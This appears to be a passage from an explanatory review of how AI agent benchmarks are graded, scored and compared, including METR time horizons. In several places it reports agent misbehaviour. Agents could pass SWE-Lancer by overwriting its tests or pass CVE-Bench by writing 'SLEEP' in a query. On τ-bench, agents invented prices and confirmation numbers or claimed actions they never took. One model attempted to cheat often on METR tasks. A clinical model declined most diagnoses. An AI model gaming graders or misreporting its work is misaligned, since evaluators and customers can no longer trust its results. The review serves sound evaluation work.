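The counts are less informative than the measured effects, partly because they give minor and serious faults the same weight. In the itemised results, the only task validity fault recorded for MLE-bench is that its instructions don't state the versions of tools such as Python, and that was apparently enough to place it among the seven. The paper also doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of validity. Its main text uses τ-bench as an example of poor task validity, but the itemised results list the same problem under outcome validity.

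| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible tasks | An agent that returns nothing passes 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the tests | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Test inputs are too uniform | Overstates correct programs by about 31 points |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unreliable LLM judge | Overstates success by 1.4 to 5.2 points |
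| OSWorld, browser tasks | Live websites changed after release | Understates one agent's success by 28 points |

The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show what an agent could score without doing the work. The figures for KernelBench and OSWorld come from the output of real AI systems, so they are better evidence that published results were wrong. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 browser tasks had stopped working because the grader relied on details of web pages that had since changed.

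Zhu and colleagues document one repair, to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark outside the ten. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and learns about its contents from the delay. The grader checked the database's log for the pause command, SLEEP, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This fault and a second one had inflated scores, and using the checklist during development reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points. The findings on the original ten describe their 2025 versions, and later revisions may give different results. In 2026, a separate study found that τ-bench still marked some legitimate solutions as wrong.

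### A procedure for checking a grader

The full checklist has more than 40 items. For someone who is building a benchmark or deciding whether to trust one, most of them fit into a short sequence of tests:

1. Fix the environment. State the version of every tool, restore the starting state before each task, and replace live websites with saved copies. If an outside service fails during a run, stop the run instead of scoring it as the agent's failure.
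2. Put the answers and tests where the agent can neither read nor change them. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could still replace the files inside without knowing the password.
3. Write a reference solution for every task and send it through the grader. If it fails, the task or the grader is broken.
4. Run agents that should fail. One should do nothing, one should guess, and one should list every possible answer. Any passes set a floor below which a real agent's score means little.
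5. Try to break the grader with difficult cases. For text, use correct answers in unusual wording and wrong answers that contain the right words. For code, use unusual inputs. For a judge, compare its verdicts with those of experts and run it several times on the same work.
6. Run a small pilot and read the surprising results. If good agents always fail an easy task, it may be impossible, and if weak agents pass a hard one, it may have a shortcut.
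7. Publish the errors that remain, with an estimate of their size, the statistical uncertainty, and the scores of people and of the do-nothing agent.

The do-nothing agent in the fourth step takes minutes to write and would have exposed the fault in τ-bench immediately, yet at least seven of the ten benchmarks did not report a score for one. The third step is more expensive in medicine because someone with clinical training has to write or check each solution, but it catches the errors most likely to penalise a good agent.

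Even a grader tested in advance can record unsound passes. Sediqin and colleagues examined 84 passes by five agents on a set of professional tasks. They reran the graders, traced where the answers came from, compared the agents' final claims with the outcomes, and repeated each task five times. Only 19 passes, or 22.6%, met all four checks. On a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 42.2% of 180 passes did. A pass also failed the checks if the agent's results varied too much between runs, so the other passes were not necessarily false.

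### Did the agent follow the rules?

A grader that checks only the final state gives full marks to an agent that reached it improperly. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls this "corrupt success" and measured how common it was on τ-bench, where agents handle requests from airline and retail customers under a written policy. It found that between 27% and 78% of reported successes involved a violation along the way.

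The study tested three models, with four runs per task. GPT-5 then judged each run by reading the transcript alongside the policy and the expected solution. A success still counted only if the agent met six conditions: its actions obeyed the policy, it described the policy correctly, it did what it said it had done, it reported data accurately, it respected the customer's wishes, and it answered the customer's questions.

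| Model and domain | Reported success | Success with no violation | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The extra conditions changed the ranking as well as the scores. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on retail tasks by the usual measure, but fell well behind once violations counted. It often invented details such as prices and confirmation numbers. A database check could not catch these because they appeared only in the conversation. GPT-5 tended to promise an action after the customer agreed to it and then not carry it out, much like the clinical agents that recommended a referral without ordering one.

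The researchers read all 131 flagged airline cases and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. This is strong evidence that the flagged violations were real, but a check of flagged cases can't find violations the judge missed, so the true shares could be higher. This matters most for GPT-5, which judged its own transcripts and may have missed some of its own mistakes.

The violations in the range also differ greatly in seriousness. An agent fails whether it misdescribes a refund rule in passing or issues a forbidden refund, and Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future. Their results come from customer service with older models, so the percentages should not be applied to research or medicine. The results do show that a final-state score can miss many violations wherever an agent has to follow rules and inform people.

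Process grading can also explain why an agent scored as it did, and it doesn't always need an LLM judge. Li and colleagues used fixed rules to calculate three process scores for agents improving programs and models. The scores measure whether the agent finds a good direction early, how often its changes run correctly, and whether it keeps its gains and recovers from setbacks. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same final scores (0.663 and 0.652) and identical scores for direction. But GPT-5.5 was better at making changes that ran correctly (0.958 against 0.889), while Gemini was better at keeping gains and recovering from setbacks (0.920 against 0.858).

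A developer could use that difference to decide what to improve. But the method requires tasks that return a reliable score after every attempt, and most clinical work provides no such score. Any fault in the score also affects the results, so an agent that exploits the grader would appear to be making steady progress.

### Scoring a clinical route when several are correct

Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather, writing in PLOS Medicine, propose scoring a clinical agent's whole course of decisions for sensible and timely actions, safety and use of resources. For example, when a patient has abdominal pain, history-taking should guide the blood tests, which guide the scans and the treatment. An agent that orders every scan at once may reach the right diagnosis, but it exposes the patient to unnecessary procedures and costs. An agent that recommends a drug without checking for contraindications has acted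 unsafely even if the patient turns out to have none.

A grader that measured how far an agent strayed from one doctor's sequence of tests would mark down sound alternatives, because good doctors often approach the same case differently. *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning* argues that different lines of reasoning can reasonably lead to different decisions, partly because patients weigh risks and benefits differently. ClinEnv already has this problem with treatments, as the patient with pancreatitis showed.

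Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather accept the point and recommend that panels of clinicians define acceptable ranges of practice based on guidelines and observed care. This is a better standard than a single reference, but the panels would have to agree on the ranges and update them as medicine changes. For rare conditions, there may be too few experts or too little evidence to define a range with confidence.

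The three parts of the proposal depend on such ranges to different degrees. Measuring resource use requires only a count or a price list, as in the benchmark by Nori and colleagues, though someone still has to judge whether an expensive test was worthwhile. Many safety rules also allow several routes. For example, an agent that must check a patient's potassium before ordering a replacement can still decide what else to look up and in what order. Most of the disagreement is about whether each action was appropriate, so a builder most needs clinicians who would have treated the patient differently when grading that part.

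## Choosing attempts, budgets and comparisons with people

A grader judges a single run. Before combining those judgments into a score, evaluators have to decide how many attempts the agent gets, how much time and money it can spend, and which scaffold runs it. A score therefore applies to a particular combination of model, scaffold, budget and number of attempts.

Published comparisons often vary several conditions at once. *Pro² Agent* (2026) compares its agent with other systems on MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle contests. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 won medals in 64.9% of contests with 12 hours per contest, and one running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash won medals in 70.2% with 24 hours and up to two GPUs. The second result could reflect a better scaffold or just the extra time. Pro² Agent reached 76.0% in a single run with 48 hours per contest.

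### Passing once and passing every time

The usual score, *pass@1*, is the share of tasks an agent completes in a single attempt, averaged over runs if there are several. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If every attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

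If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of three independent attempts, its pass@3 is 87.5% and its pass^3 is 12.5%, so it can look excellent or poor depending on the measure.

In practice p is unknown, and evaluators estimate both measures from n recorded runs of a task, of which c succeeded. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

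These formulas compute pass@k as the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success, and pass^k as the share that contain only successes. Suppose an agent passes a task in three of five runs. The five runs form ten pairs, of which one contains only failures and three contain only successes, so pass@2 is 90% and pass^2 is 30%. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

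GPT-5.5 and the other leading models each passed all three runs on far more of the 100 *PhysicianBench* consultations than they would have if every consultation were equally hard for that model. The middle column of figures shows the rate expected in that case, which is the model's pass@1 cubed.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass^3 if all tasks were equally hard | Actual pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 10% | 28% |
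| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 3% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 2% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 1% | 9% |

An agent therefore solves some tasks reliably and reliably fails others. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 139 of its 300 attempts, and 84 of those successes came from the 28 tasks it always passed. The other 55 came from tasks it passed once or twice, so there must have been between 28 and 55 such tasks. That leaves between 17 and 44 tasks that it failed every time. A hospital could make good use of this consistency if it knew in advance which consultations the agent would reliably handle and which it would reliably fail, but pass^k does not identify them.

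Liu and colleagues print a different formula for pass^k, (c/n)ᵏ, which would give a task passed in two of three runs a credit of about 30%. But their published values are all whole percentages, so they evidently counted only the tasks passed in all three runs.

Which measure to use depends on what happens to failed attempts. Pass@k suits work where a quick and reliable check can identify a good attempt, as when a researcher tries to speed up a program. In a clinic, someone would have to recognise the one sound treatment plan among three, which may take as long as writing it. Pass^k is more informative there because each failure may reach a patient.

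Li and colleagues tested seven models as research agents on 36 tasks, scored from 0 to 1. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 on the average of three runs but only 0.122 on the best of three, because weaker models could often find a competitive solution but did so less consistently. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.739 at about $90 per attempt. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.772 on the best of three attempts, and all three attempts together cost about $50, so it was the better buy for a user who can score every attempt.

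### How much 75 tasks can show

On *HealthAgentBench*, the set of 75 tasks with scans, slides and patient data, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43 tasks (57.3%) and GPT-6 Astra passed 38 (50.7%). A confidence interval shows how far such a score might be from the agent's pass rate on a much larger set of similar tasks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which behaves well with small samples. For an observed share p̂ of n tasks, its ends are

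[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.573 and n = 75, the interval is centred on 57.0% and extends 10.9 points each way, from about 46% to 68%. For GPT-6 Astra it runs from about 40% to 62%. Both calculations treat the tasks as random draws from some larger population. The builders actually picked them to cover different diseases and levels of difficulty, so the intervals are only a rough guide to other work.

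The two intervals overlap heavily, which makes the comparison between the agents look less certain than it is. Each interval reflects the chance that the 75 tasks were unusually hard or easy. But both agents attempted the same tasks, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores and left much of the difference intact. McNemar's test accounts for this pairing by counting only the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed.

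The category results limit how those tasks could have split. GPT-6 Astra passed one prediction task and at least one CT task that Opus 5.5 failed. To finish five tasks ahead, Opus 5.5 must have passed at least seven that Astra failed. The split most favourable to Opus 5.5 is therefore seven to two, and two equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. If the scores were treated as coming from separate sets of tasks, that probability would be about 41%. Pairing the results by task therefore strengthens the evidence considerably, but not enough to establish that Opus 5.5 is better.

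The conclusion is much firmer for the older Claude Opus 5, which passed 24 tasks. Even if it and Opus 5.5 had passed none of the same tasks, the least favourable case, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time.

Because each agent attempted each task only once, we can't tell how much its score would change on a repeat. A score of 43 could come from an agent that always solves the same 43 tasks, or from one with a 57% chance at every task, which could easily score anywhere from 35 to 51. Nor can we tell whether a pass on any one task was dependable or lucky. Cost was probably not a decisive obstacle to running all the tasks a second time, since one run with Opus 5.5, the most expensive model on the cost-performance frontier, cost about $354 at list prices.

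Repeated runs do not replace additional tasks, however. GPT-5.5's three scores on *PhysicianBench* differed by only a point or two, so its average on those 100 consultations is quite dependable. Its score on a different 100 could still be noticeably different.

### More time, more tokens, more submissions

In RE-Bench, from 2024, AI agents and human experts worked on the same machine-learning engineering problems. Agents did better than the experts when both had two hours, but worse when both had more time. METR (2026), the evaluation organisation behind RE-Bench, suggests that agents could find only certain kinds of improvement, and that they found these quickly and then ran out, while people continued to make progress. This would also explain why running an agent twice does not double the gain.

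That result no longer describes what agents can do. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which converts METR's run logs into passes and failures, lists pass rates of 1% for o1-preview, 38% for GPT-5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. The page doesn't state the pass mark, so we can't convert the 97% into human hours, but a rate that high leaves little room for improvement. On Singularity-Bench, which uses different tasks, Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline on five of six.

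The pattern had not disappeared by July 2026, at least on a problem people had already worked on intensively. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR let each agent spend up to $10,000 over five days and estimated what it calls the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which a person would achieve the same improvement as the agent.

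GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no speedup beyond random variation in the timings. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, with horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. People needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1%, so they could have matched Opus 4.8's final result for under $4,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because their set-up gave them constant access to 32 GPUs and experiments made up most of the cost in most runs. METR thinks a more efficient set-up would save money but probably wouldn't lead to much larger improvements. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for only about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's, since some of the rest worked only for this exact target.

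Budgets also matter in tests that don't compare models with people. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. The team ran every task five times under each set of conditions.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Extended limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
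|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (health conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. On these problems, the two oldest models levelled off early while newer ones generally kept improving, so a fixed low budget can hide progress between model generations. HealthBench scores barely changed when the token limit was more than 600 times higher. A low HealthBench score is therefore unlikely to mean that the model ran out of tokens, although a different scaffold might still raise it.

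Part of the gain on some tests came from letting the models submit more than once. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 9 points when the models received no feedback and 25 when they learned whether each answer was right. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any submission was correct, so the result is closer to pass@k than to pass@1. Counting only the first or last submission lowered most scores, especially on HealthBench. Models there often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a doctor who receives the final version would often get the worse answer.

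### The same model in different software

Changes to the scaffold can look like progress in the model. In February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the research organisation Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for this software benchmark. It then retested key models and found that their performance had improved "significantly". Epoch AI doesn't give the size of the gain or how much each change contributed. Its graph now leaves out the older results by default, which is sensible because anyone comparing a score from January with one from March would have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for an improvement in the models.

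The clearest clinical example is *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, published in npj Digital Medicine in February 2026. It tested Meta's Llama-4 alone and inside three versions of OpenManus, an open-source agent system with tools such as web search. The results on 214 of AgentClinic's simulated consultations were as follows.

| Set-up | Correct diagnoses | Tokens per case |
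|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 alone | 51.4% | 14,576 |
| Original OpenManus | 48.1% | 92,954 |
| With instructions to act as a physician's assistant | 56.5% | 142,316 |
| With further encouragement to use tools | 60.3% | 168,957 |

Different instructions changed the score of the same model in the same agent system by 12 points, and the best version used almost 12 times as many tokens as the model alone. None of the three versions differed significantly from Llama-4 alone on McNemar's test. On a larger set of 862 hard exam questions, a smaller gain, from 23.2% to 30.3%, was statistically significant. The 9-point gain in the consultations may also be real, but 214 cases were too few to confirm it.

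GPT-4.1 scored only 1.4% in these consultations, although the older GPT-4 had scored 52% in the original AgentClinic study. The researchers attribute the low score to GPT-4.1's safety restrictions. On a related set of cases with images, the model gave no diagnosis more than 93% of the time. A near-zero score is a reason to read the transcripts before drawing conclusions about a model's medical knowledge.

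Whether a scaffold helps also depends on the model and the baseline. *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested MDAgents, a framework in which several copies of a model confer like specialists. On hard exam questions, MDAgents raised o3-mini's score from 27.8% to 35.1%, but asking o3-mini to reason step by step already brought it to about 33%. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, MDAgents scored 17.2%, below the 19.7% for step-by-step reasoning. *AI Agents in Clinical Medicine*, a systematic review of 20 studies, found that every agent system beat its underlying model. The original OpenManus is a counterexample, and Shao and colleagues' results suggest that some of the published advantages would shrink against a well-prompted model.

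Evaluators can run every model in the same scaffold or run each one in its developer's own. *PhysicianBench* uses one simple scaffold for all 12 models, so differences in score come from the models, although the scaffold may suit some better than others. *HealthAgentBench* runs GPT models in Codex and Claude models in Claude Code, which is closer to what a customer would use. Its results therefore compare combinations of model and scaffold, and Opus 5.5's five-task lead over GPT-6 Astra might be partly due to Claude Code. Li and colleagues tried both approaches with GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code. Using the models' own scaffolds made results more consistent between runs but barely changed the best of three attempts or the ranking. Results from the scaffold a buyer will actually use are more useful to that buyer, while a researcher comparing models learns more from a shared one.

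### What a human baseline has to state

A human baseline is the result of people who did the same tasks under stated conditions. According to METR, most benchmarks that test agents on improving AI training report no human baseline, or only a score after 8 or 40 hours. Where a baseline does exist, readers need at least the following information to interpret it:

- Who took part, and how many. Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, compared an agent with more than 14,000 simulation runs by medical students and with one expert emergency physician. This gives a very good picture of students, but a single expert can't show how much experts differ.
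- Which tools they had. The physicians in the sequential diagnosis study by Nori and colleagues worked without search engines or reference works, which few doctors would accept with a difficult case.
- How long they worked, and how many attempts count. On PaperBench, the replication benchmark, people scored 41% and the best agent 27% on the same papers, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). The blogger joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, notes that the human figure is the best of three attempts and that people had four times as long.
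- How they were paid. An expert on a flat fee has a reason to stop at an acceptable answer, while one competing for a bonus may keep improving it.
- Whether they already knew the setting. One NanoGPT contributor spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning the code and the submission process. The same person's latest took about ten minutes, though the contributor called that unrepresentative.

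Time comparisons should also include success rates. *EpiBench* (2026), which tests agents on research workflows, reports that experts with PhDs took about 39 hours to complete the benchmark and the models took 7 to 26. The agents succeeded far less often than the experts, so these figures don't show that an agent would finish the same work sooner. A fairer measure would be the time per correct result, including the time someone spends finding and repairing failures.

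Researchers sometimes have to estimate human effort after the fact, and their conclusions can depend on the estimate. METR based its figure of $2,500 of human labour per 1% improvement partly on interviews with two NanoGPT contributors, who recalled spending between 5 and 40 hours on each of six records. It also had a language model estimate the hours from the code, but the results agreed only weakly with the contributors' estimates. The figure leaves out earlier research and background thinking, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year. If the true figure is $1,000, Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon falls from $3,300 to $120, and if it is $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 remain fairly close under all three assumptions, so the comparison between agents is much more reliable than the comparison with people.

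## Measuring the length of task an agent can finish

Scores of 46% on one benchmark and 57% on another do not measure how large a job either agent can handle. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* proposed a common unit, the time a skilled person needs for the same task. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which its success rate is 50%. METR chose length because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out single steps.

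The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the time an agent can work unattended. An agent with a two-hour horizon might need only half an hour for a task that takes a person two hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR first works out how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people finish in two, four and eight hours, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while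 checking the task.

The agent then attempts every task six times, which comes to about 1,000 runs. Programs mark the results, and reviewers look at any run that may have involved cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 towards 0, to the agent's successes and failures. The curve gives the chance of success P on a task that takes a person time t:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

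Here h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the result is one half whatever the value of b. The formula can also be written as a straight line in the logarithm of time,

ln(P / (1 − P)) = −b (ln t − ln h),

so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, 2⁻ᵇ. METR uses the logarithm because its tasks range from seconds to many hours.

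The 50% chance of success at an agent's horizon is an average across tasks, and the agent may reliably pass some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first version of the test. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Agents also had a mixture of reliable successes and reliable failures on the *PhysicianBench* consultations.

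### A ten-hour horizon and work that must not fail

If an agent has a horizon of 10 hours and b is 0.86, each doubling of task length cuts its odds of success by about 45%. Solving the formula for t gives the task length at which the agent has any chosen success rate.

| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 99% | 3 minutes |
| 95% | 20 minutes |
| 90% | 47 minutes |
| 80% | 2 hours |
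| 50% | 10 hours |
| 23% | 40 hours |

The task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is about 200 times shorter than its horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent that completes half of the programming tasks that take a person more than a day may therefore be unsuitable for a five-minute task that must almost never go wrong, such as ordering a drug without supervision.

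Even the three-minute figure is an extrapolation, because the slope, b, depends heavily on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and the formula applies that slope to tasks the agent rarely fails. With the same ten-hour horizon, the 99% point would be 17 seconds if b were 0.6 and 13 minutes if b were 1.2. METR warns that even its 80% figures are not independent measurements, because a single curve with two parameters is fitted to all the results. If an agent improves only on very long tasks, its curve becomes flatter, which can lower its 80% horizon even though it has not become worse at any task.

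METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. That seems reasonable because an agent that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 tasks in a row about one time in 20. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks have faulty graders or impossible instructions. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, so every agent's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

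### Version 1.1 and its estimates

METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the test in January. It added 73 tasks, and it removed 15 and revised 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or an agent could easily cheat. This raised the total from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different software for running the agents, but this explains only a small part of the change in the estimates.

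| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows are the January figures. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting error, which changed its estimates somewhat. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR and doesn't take the 12 hours literally.

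METR calculates the intervals by repeating the analysis on random resamples of the tasks and runs. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the wide intervals suggest because the models attempt the same tasks, as on *HealthAgentBench*. METR still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

From 2019 to 2025, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months in both versions of the test. Version 1.1 added a few dozen tasks and shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 by about a fifth, from 165 to 131 days. It lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones, which METR attributes mainly to slight differences in the difficulty of the new tasks.

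### Why very long tasks are scarce

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because the agent passed most of the tasks METR had available. Tasks that an agent nearly always passes give little information about its horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to half. For a logistic curve with a known slope, the information from each task is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the agent's chance of passing. This is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.02 when P is 98%, so one task near the horizon gives about as much information as 13 easy ones. For Opus 4.6, the useful tasks were mostly among the 31 longest, and METR had measured human times for only five of those.

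Timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR paid its contractors $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, according to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*. At those rates, paying three people to do one 40-hour task would cost $6,000 to $12,000 before bonuses, and METR would discard the time of anyone who failed. Running the agents is expensive too, as METR's NanoGPT test showed. Even with the existing suite, an evaluation that should take about a day usually takes at least one to two weeks, because the software breaks or tasks need repair.

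A long task also gives an agent more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from. If the risk of such a mistake were the same in every hour, an agent with a 50% success rate on ten-hour tasks would have a 6.7% risk per hour and would finish only 6% of 40-hour tasks. The logistic curve above gives 23%. Only tests on 40-hour tasks can show which figure is more accurate, and agents that notice and repair their own mistakes might do better than either.

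Very long jobs are also hard to turn into test tasks because most projects that last for months involve colleagues, managers or customers. METR's tasks are self-contained, and METR says that none involves a back-and-forth with a person, so it can't say whether an agent with a three-year horizon could work alone for three years or only with a manager's usual feedback.

### After the suite ran out

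METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In June METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how the model's attempts to cheat were treated. METR detected such attempts more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold.

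METR has since turned to smaller sets of harder tasks. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September on five tasks, including a restricted version of the NanoGPT contest and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next general update, appeared on 20 November and added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

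Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes these figures from the news outlet The Information. The new suite extends the scale to longer tasks, but Faisal adds that most of its human times are estimates, so measured times are still scarce.

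In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. But they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier, models had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has too few tasks of this kind to establish a trend yet.

### Whose hours, and at what work

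The horizon depends greatly on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to use a computer by looking at the screen, partly because they perceived the screen poorly. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with about two hours for software.

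Task length doesn't always predict difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known prices, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. METR says it doesn't know why, since one would expect expensive jobs to take longer and agents to fail at them more often. If length and success were unrelated, a fitted horizon would mean very little.

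The human times also come from people who are new to the project. METR compares its contractors to a new hire or a freelancer, who has to read the instructions and learn the code first. On problems from METR's own software, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. If that ratio held elsewhere, someone who knew the project would finish a 12-hour task in between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes. The comparison covers only METR's own code, but it is a good reason not to equate a 12-hour horizon with a day and a half of an experienced employee's work.

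METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. A program can grade them, few have tight limits on resources, a single mistake seldom makes the agent fail, and the agent works alone in an environment that changes only when it acts. METR reports that agents do worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when graders assess the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

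### Does the trend survive if the level is wrong?

Witkin thinks METR should have given its results on messy tasks much more prominence. METR scored its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, and in the original 2025 study no model passed more than 30% of the messiest half. The best models then had horizons of about an hour, so the 30% doesn't show how current agents would do. But Witkin's point about the headline figure is fair, because the horizon measures how agents do on METR's mixture of tasks, and a reader who sees only that figure would expect too much of them on the messier jobs that engineers often face.

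METR replies that the trend matters more than the level. It found a similar though noisier trend on subsets of tasks chosen by messiness. It also calculated that if every measured horizon were ten times too long, forecasts of when agents will reach a given horizon would shift by only about two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each, or one year at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

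This works only if the errors are about the same for short and long tasks, and Witkin argues that they are not. Specialists might finish a long task in a fraction of the contractors' time but save little on a short one. If so, the true horizons have grown more slowly than measured. Agents may also have seen some answers in training, since about a third of the tasks in HCAST, the largest source of METR's tasks, have public solutions.

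A rough calculation suggests that the first objection could matter more for recent progress than for the long-run trend. Suppose METR overstates the length of the longest tasks fivefold compared with the shortest, and the error grows steadily across a 10,000-fold range of lengths. The long-run doubling time would then rise only slightly, from 7 months to about 8.5. But the length of task an agent could finish rose only about 90-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, and a fivefold error within that range would remove more than a third of the doublings. METR acknowledges that errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could make it misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

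Two later analyses of METR's data partly support each side. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the trend by introducing an error that varies with task length.

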